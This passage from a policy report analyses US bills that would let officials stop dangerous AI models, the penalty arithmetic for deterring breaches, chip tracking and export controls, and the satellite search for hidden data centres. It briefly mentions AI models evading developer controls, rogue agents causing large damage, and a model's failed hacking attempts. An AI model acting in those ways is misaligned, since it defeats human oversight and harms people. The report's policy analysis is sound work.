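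It also shows how not to design the power. The Center for American Progress warns that because the administration keeps its standards for reviewing models secret, a president could give one party's campaign early access to a new model, or block a company while approving a competitor in which his family had invested. The Center accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

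### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals now in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The table gives the July terms of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

| Bill | What the government could block | On what finding | How soon |
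|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use or release of a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | As soon as officials make a preliminary finding |
| MONITOR Act | Release | None needed, since the developer must obtain approval | Before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Release, and growth in capabilities beyond a set rate | Failure to meet government standards; serious and immediate danger for emergency orders | Emergency orders almost at once, most other powers after 18 months |

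The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains how a FRONTIER stop order would work. The largest developers would each hire an independent, government-licensed verification organisation, which would have access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

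That procedure addresses most of the complaints about June. The July version would also have made the procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer have used export controls for that purpose.

But the July definitions would have left large gaps. Their test for a catastrophic risk was close to SB 53's (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), so a model that only doubled the speed of AI research would not have met it. The bill also covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The regulator could raise that threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, so a stop order could not have applied to a dangerous model trained with less compute.

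The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. Because the approval is tied to release, a company could presumably still use an unapproved model for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. CAISI could also require a developer to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill's sponsors also promise civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline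 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The draft's main weakness is that most of these powers wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP when the bill passes would need only about 7 × 10^24 by then. In the same period, China's developers could close a gap of four to eight months at least twice.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a big change from a few months earlier. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that a June draft could displace all three state laws. In September, Senate negotiators still wanted to combine a federal blocking power with an override of state law, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

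In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk that met SB 53's threshold for deaths or damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says this would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. That seems right after what happened in June, though the government's current freedom to block models comes from stretching export law.

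Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies propose to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet department to police the AI industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Inspectors would need a measurable definition of superintelligence to enforce the ban.

### What it takes to deter a breach

Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, the chance that the government detects and proves the breach is q, and the penalty is F. If the company cares only about money, a breach is unprofitable when

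q × F > G, so the chance of detection must exceed G / F

Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue. At the same rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a fine of 3% of that would be about $2 billion.

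In this example, skipping a safety test lets a company of this size launch a model one month early. The table uses two assumed figures for the profit from each month on sale, $500 million and $3 billion.

| Penalty | Detection chance needed if a month is worth $500 million | If a month is worth $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | Impossible: the gain is 500 times the fine | Impossible |
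| $1 million a day for 30 days | Impossible: the gain is 17 times the fine | Impossible |
| 3% of turnover, about $2 billion | 25% | Impossible: the gain is 1.5 times the fine |
| Three-month stop order | 33% | 33% |

A stop order can deter a breach because its cost to the company rises with the value of the model. If the breach brings the launch forward by *m* months and the order keeps the model off the market for *s* months, the chance of detection needed to deter the breach is just over *m* / *s*. The regulator doesn't need to know what the model is worth. The cost to the company is probably higher than this calculation assumes, since customers who leave during a stop may not return. The regulator can also issue the order before any harm is done, while a fine comes afterwards.

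Fines linked to turnover are also weaker when a company is growing quickly, because the EU bases them on the previous financial year. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would put the maximum fine at about $170 million, which would not deter a company that expected to gain $500 million by breaking the rules.

A stop order also needs a means of enforcement. The July FRONTIER Act would have fined a company that defied one up to $10 million per violation per day. The maximum fine for a single violation would be about 5% of the roughly $185 million Anthropic takes in each day, and a company could treat that as a cost of continuing. The Act would also have made wilful violations crimes, which matters more because executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves. A cloud company could also cut off a developer that rents its chips, but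 not a developer that owns its own data centre.

The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputation and executives' consciences, all of which favour compliance. But if executives believe that one more training run would give them a decisive lead worth trillions, no fine is large enough to deter them, and the government has to stop the run.

### How enforcement can fail

A regulator needs people who can judge the evidence. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If six companies each released four important models a year, reviewing them all at that rate would take about 650 person-weeks, or 14 people working full time. That is a small team by government standards, but nearly everyone qualified could earn far more at a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology points to an earlier problem, which is that the most important duties in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework,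 including outside audits, depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. A law that sets deadlines before those methods exist will produce audits that are on time but prove little.

The regulator would also depend on the company's own data. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would have chosen and hired its own assessor, and the bill did not protect whistleblowers. Its heavier reporting duties applied only to developers with both more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only for research would have been exempt from those duties, even though secret self-improvement would be hardest to notice in such a laboratory.

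An official may have the legal power to stop a model without knowing how to do it. Bureau of AI asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who may order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. If a model runs in a dozen data centres for thousands of business customers, someone has to know which customers' operations will fail when it goes offline. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies under the bill (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Adding regular shutdown drills would cost little.

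Appeals can take longer than training. A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100s would last 174 days. If a judge suspended a stop order on the first day and took six months to rule, the company would finish training before the ruling, and a government win would come too late to stop it. Congress could prevent this by keeping the order in force during the appeal and requiring the court to rule within a few weeks. An innocent company would lose those weeks of training, which is a good reason to make the first order short.

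Companies sometimes threaten to move abroad. For a large company, the threat is mostly bluff, at least while it wants American customers. The July FRONTIER Act covered any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so an American company could not have escaped it by renting chips in another country. Inspectors could not have entered the foreign data center, but American courts could still have reached the company's managers, assets and customers. A few researchers who left to found a new company abroad would be much harder to stop.

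No order can recall weights that a developer has already published, so approval before release is the last useful check on an open-weight model. An emergency power that requires evidence of imminent harm would probably come too late.

### The case against strict powers

The plainest objection is cost. With a model worth $500 million a month, a mistaken 45-day order would cost the company about $740 million, and its customers would lose the use of the model as well. Counting only the company's loss, an order is worth issuing if

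chance that the danger is real > cost of the order / damage it would prevent

Officials would need to be at least 74% sure if the damage would be $1 billion, the minimum in the July FRONTIER Act, but only 0.4% sure if it would be $200 billion. Amodei has warned that rogue agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Opponents of strict powers can fairly reply that such estimates are guesses, and that an official who multiplies a tiny probability by a huge loss can justify stopping anything. That is a strong argument for requiring written findings and keeping orders short, but not for denying officials the power to stop a model.

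Another worry is that regulation protects large firms. If compliance costs $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on it and a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 40%. The usual answer is to exempt small developers. The July FRONTIER Act did so with tiers, requiring independent verification only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Exemptions don't solve the whole problem, because licensing also favors companies with good contacts in Washington, especially when the standards are secret. Small firms would be better off with published standards than under the present system, which has no standards but still lets the administration hold back a model.

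Companies also argue that they should write the detailed rules because they understand the technology better than officials do. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations rejected this argument and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and companies' failure to be fully open about them. The companies are right about expertise, but banks also know their business better than examiners do, and they don't set their own capital requirements. The companies' expertise is a reason for the government to consult them and hire people like their staff.

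When rivals are close, the most important objection to stop orders is that the United States could lose some or all of its lead. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A 45-day order followed by a 90-day order would last nearly four and a half months. If the orders halted all American progress, they would use up all of a four-month lead, or more than half of an eight-month one.

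An order against one model would set the United States back only by the gap between its best developer and its second-best, often a matter of weeks, because other American companies would carry on. The country would lose much more if officials stopped every company at once, or if approval took months for every model. The 12 days that OpenAI waited in the summer were about a tenth of a four-month lead, and Washington could accept a delay of that length for the few models that raise serious concern. The number of longer delays it could accept depends largely on whether Chinese developers can get enough chips to close the gap.

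## Tracking chips and enforcing export controls

Most of the chips that Chinese AI developers want to buy come from a supply chain with very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic chip. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale.

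Chips are the easiest input to AI development to track because they are physical objects with serial numbers, and anyone counting new ones can start at a handful of factories. Researchers, by contrast, can change employers, and data and training methods can cross borders as files. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could even halt chip production if tracking failed. They consider only technical feasibility, and halting production would be an extreme step for the world economy.

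### From the factory to the server rack

| Step | What an inspector can count | How chips can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the logic chips | Wafers, and the working chips cut from them | A front company places an order for a barred customer |
| Three companies make the memory | Memory stacks delivered for packaging | A buyer diverts memory to chips made elsewhere |
| TSMC or a contractor packages and tests the parts | Finished chips and their serial numbers | Staff record working chips as scrap |
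| A manufacturer builds the servers | The chips in each server | A reseller hides the final customer |
| A freight company ships them | Customs declarations and export licences | Smugglers change the labels or the destination |
| A data centre installs them | Chips in the racks | The owner resells them |
| Customers use them | Rental records | A customer hides who owns it |

An inspector can compare the records of different companies. Suppose each chip needs six memory stacks and the packager reports a million finished chips, which would use six million stacks. If the memory makers delivered seven million, the companies would have to explain the extra million, which is enough for about 167,000 more chips.

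American law already requires chip factories to do some of this work. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which sets checks for chipmakers and for companies that package and test chips. If the designer of an advanced chip is not on an approved or authorised list, the factory must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre product. A revision in November 2026 left factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

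Tracking gets harder after the chips leave the factory, because more companies handle them. If one chip in 200 went missing from a registry at each of five handovers, about 25,000 of every million would be untracked by the end. That many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in under four months. Far fewer untracked chips would be enough to exceed a lower compute limit.

Spot checks can catch large diversions cheaply. If a buyer has moved a fraction *f* of its chips and an inspector asks to see *n* of them, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one is missing is

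1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a company has diverted 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who checks 30 has a 96% chance of detecting it. If it has diverted only 100, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. The inspector also has to read the serial number from the chip itself, because a sticker on a server case is weak evidence.

### What the ownership counts show

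Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including small known companies and unknown owners. Manufacturers have kept shipping chips since the count, so these totals are now too low.

An untraced chip may belong to a university, a bank or a small cloud company that has never published what it owns, so it was not necessarily smuggled. Koopmanschap and Barten say only that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. But even one per cent of the remaining 3.36 million would be about 34,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 weeks if they were as fast as H100s.

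The facilities Epoch has identified house only about 15% of the total, or three million chips, although it looked only for large sites. For most of the other chips, outsiders may know who bought them but not which buildings they are in or who is using them.

### What American law lets China buy

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but policy has changed direction several times since the start of 2025. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it was unclear in the meantime which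 parts still applied.

The government was also inconsistent on ownership. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before that, although Trump administration officials dispute that there was a gap.

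The biggest relaxation came in January 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for all advanced chips. They now consider some of them, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. In early December 2026 the position was roughly this:

| What a Chinese company wants | What the law says |
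|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | It needs a licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| H200-class chips | It needs a licence, which officials consider case by case |
| Chips below the performance limits | It can usually buy them without a licence |
| Chips for a subsidiary abroad | The same rules apply as in China |
| Rented chips in another country | The data centre's supplier needs a licence above a set amount of computing |

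Under the licence conditions in the Federal Register, a seller's H200 shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its H200 shipments to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 200,000 to China. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, so 200,000 H200s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. A generous licensing policy could easily supply China with more computing power than smugglers do.

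*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Congress may soon tighten the law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

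### How many chips smugglers move

All estimates of chip smuggling are rough because successful smugglers leave few records. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They had to rely largely on reported cases, which show that smuggling happens on a large scale but not what share goes unreported.

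Court cases give firmer numbers for individual schemes. In 2025 the owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, as many as the company in the earlier examples needed for a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Prosecutors said others in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

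A much larger case has not yet led to a conviction. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state agency Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 67,000 chips, nearly half of Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for all of 2024. If prosecutors prove most of the alleged transfers, the true total is probably well above 140,000 by now.

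On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

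Both statements could be true, because chips sold to a properly checked customer can still be smuggled if that customer, or a later buyer, resells them. The law therefore can't rely on checks at the point of sale. Huang's admission settles the old argument about whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much there is.

The senators are also investigating the government's role, and the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

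### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A regulator could find out where a chip is without visiting it by measuring how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance *d* to the chip can be no more than

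d ≤ c × t / 2

where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. The Chinese island province of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. So the chip can't be in China, provided that the reply really came from it.

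A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Light travels through optical fibre at only about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and busy equipment adds delay. A chip in Singapore could take 20 milliseconds to answer because of a bad connection. The owner can also add delay deliberately but can't remove the travel time, so a chip can appear farther away than it is, never nearer. A good system therefore needs trusted servers close to where chips are supposed to be, and using several can narrow down the location.

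Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this kind of check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A delay of a third of a millisecond in fibre is enough to shift the location estimate that far. This accuracy is more than enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not enough to determine which of two buildings in Singapore an inspector should visit.

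The most serious technical weakness of location checks is that a smuggler could extract the key a chip uses to answer them. A small computer in Singapore could then answer the checks while the chip works in China. The method also fails when a chip doesn't respond, because the chip may be broken, in storage, switched off or smuggled, and someone has to check in person. Even when a check works, it shows only where the chip is, not what it is computing or for whom.

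### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has its own version of these checks, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out. The software combines signal delays with operating data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), which also reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

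Requiring tracking software is useful for chips sold to known customers from now on. If a neocloud buys 10,000 chips and only 9,000 report in, Nvidia will know to ask about the other 1,000. The requirement does little about chips sold to buyers who are not neoclouds, or about chips that smugglers already have, since smugglers won't install the software.

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would give such checks a legal basis by having the Commerce Department require companies to track the advanced AI chips they ship abroad. Like the AI Overwatch Act, it was on course to join the defence bill in early December but was not yet law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods that the draft would allow: inspections of data centres, statements by the companies themselves, and location signals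 from the chips. The methods differ greatly in strength, so the Act's value depends on which one the Department chooses. If it accepts companies' own statements, it will still be relying on their promises.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia's decision to require customers to use Fleet Intelligence suggests that the basic technology works, but not that it would withstand a determined attempt to fool it.

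Customers reasonably worry about privacy. Operating data could reveal how busy a data centre is, which a competitor would like to know, and companies that rent chips may not realise that the manufacturer receives this data. In *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, Seyfferth (2026) already advises such companies in Germany on what to clarify with their providers. A law could limit the data to a chip's identity and rough location, which is all an export inspector needs.

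Foreign distrust is harder to fix. If a chip reports its location to an American company, a foreign government may suspect that the company can also send it commands. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Independent experts could examine the tracking code, but buyers would still have to trust that later updates were harmless.

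These suspicions could cost American companies sales, which is the industry's main fear. Three security companies argue in a letter described by Sputnik that reliable checks would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets. But these companies make location-tracking technology and would profit from the law, so neither side is neutral. Most buyers outside China will probably accept a location check as long as no other supplier can match Nvidia's chips in quantity.

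### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott mentions reports that Chinese companies were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not detect this, because the chips would be where they should be.

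Remote use of export-controlled chips was mostly legal until November 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US government decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to bring remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

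A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-owned companies "significant" computing power. The rule sets the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 points, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

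Chinese customers renting 760 H100s for a year could perform nearly 10^25 FLOP, about twice Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3. So the rule would stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one foreign data centre, but not from training a useful smaller one. It also wouldn't stop the company from renting 760 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. Training a single model across them would be slow, and the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. But the company could easily use the separate sites to run experiments or generate training data.

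The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips. It had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). That test is much looser than the government's, because a company with 10,000 H100s could pass it while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the legal limit.

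Controlling chip rentals depends on knowing who the customer is. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered in Dubai with a local director, and the operator might not know who was behind it. Banks face the same problem with shell companies and have never fully solved it. Even so, renting is easier to control than smuggling, because the operator keeps the chips, can record how much a customer uses, and can cut off access within minutes. That is a fair argument for licensing some rentals instead of banning them all, provided the operator is willing to enforce the license conditions.

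### Chips made in China

Almost none of these controls cover China's own chips. Huawei designs the best-known ones, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older lithography machines. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If each chip had 80% of an H100's speed and ran as efficiently, 200,000 of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. Chinese companies have since been trying hard to expand production.

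Outsiders know where the big Chinese factories are, but they can't count what comes out. They have to estimate it from a chain of guesses:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work ÷ dies per chip

Suppose a factory processes 2,000 wafers a month and cuts each into 80 large pieces of silicon, called dies, and each finished chip needs two. If 40% of the dies work, the factory produces 32,000 chips a month, or 384,000 a year. If only 20% work, it produces half as many. Manufacturers guard that percentage closely, so an outside estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The supply of memory provides a partial check on such estimates, because the United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024 and Chinese companies have struggled to make enough of their own.

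The remaining control is on chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex, and they suggest tracking the equipment as well as the chips. The MATCH Act, the third bill on its way into the defence package, would restrict equipment sales by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules. Negotiators replaced its ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a strong reason to resist.

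Equipment controls can limit how many chips China makes, but they don't show where the chips go. Chips from Chinese factories don't appear in TSMC's records or in Nvidia's tracking software, so a foreign government that wants to count them has to find the buildings where they run.

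## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

It is possible to search for undeclared data centres because AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so their owner has to install cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls. According to TechSpot, this equipment is one of the main clues Epoch AI uses to map large data centres from satellite images. Its researchers also used such images to follow xAI's Colossus 2 site near Memphis, and could make out the batteries and gas turbines that power it.

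### The traces a data centre leaves

| Trace | What an observer looks for | Does a foreign government need consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | A new hall, substation or power line | No, satellites can photograph it |
| Cooling plant | Towers, chillers and fans | No |
| Heat | Warm spots in infrared images | Not from orbit, but aircraft need access to the airspace |
| Electricity use | A large load that stays level day and night | Yes, unless spies obtain the utility's records |
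| Purchases | Transformers, chillers and network equipment | Partly, since foreign suppliers and customs records can help |
| Staff | Engineers, electricians and guards who know the site | No, but one of them has to talk |

Nuclear monitoring offers a precedent for using these traces together. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency compares satellite images with what states tell it about their nuclear work, and uses the images to plan inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests also watching for purchases of the equipment that data centres need. An image of a suspicious building is much more persuasive if a supplier's records show a delivery of 20 industrial chillers there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes then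 sending inspectors, which does require consent.

Even a perfect image may not show who uses a data centre or how much they use it. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch's admission that it may not know this even after fully analysing the building.

### How small a site satellites can pick out

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these traces become fainter at smaller sites. They measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

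A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to shed about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual.

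A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hotels, hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive external features. Its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten found support for this in an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

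Four misses prove very little. By the formula used earlier for Kimi K3's failed hacking attempts, the highest detection rate still compatible with them is

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

So the classifier might actually find half of all small sites. It could also miss some large sites despite its perfect score on them, since even finding 20 out of 20 would be compatible with missing 14% overall. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

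Knowing where to look is also harder than recognising a data centre in a picture. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings would produce 5,900 false alarms. Epoch finds candidates partly through news reports, permits and company documents, and still warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Outsiders would presumably have fewer such documents for China, so 100 megawatts may be a more realistic lower limit than ten for a public search of a secretive country.

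The limit in megawatts also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chips. Figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) imply that 10 megawatts would run and cool about 6,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's more efficient liquid-cooled chips to match nearly 11,000 H100s. As chips improve, a site of the same size and heat output can do more computing.

### How long a hidden site would need

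A compute limit is only as good as the search for sites that could break it. What the searcher needs to know is the breakout time, meaning the time between the start of a breach and the moment it yields the forbidden capability. Counting only the main training run,

breakout time in days = compute required ÷ (chips × 3.5 × 10^19)

The last number is the computation one H100 does per day in a real training run. The largest group of chips that might escape detection by satellite is 10,000, which at that rate would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

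That leaves a searcher some time, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The next table is for a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today, assuming that training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year.

| Hidden H100s | Run starts today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | Under a day | A few hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days | Under 2 days |
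| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 79 years | 13 years | 2 years | 4 months |

A site of 1,000 H100s looks like a hotel from above. It is too small today to train a model to the level of capability that now takes 10^26 operations, but in two years it could do so in less than three months. By then, a site of 10,000 H100s could do it in just over a week, so a searcher who can only find sites of that size or larger would in practice have to find them before the training run began.

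The table is pessimistic in one respect, because a secret project may not learn the newest methods as quickly as everyone else. But methods are much harder to contain than chips. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post about its proposed US–China agreement, one reply says that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. Every entry in the table would also be longer if it included experiments and reinforcement learning.

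### When a state tries to hide a site

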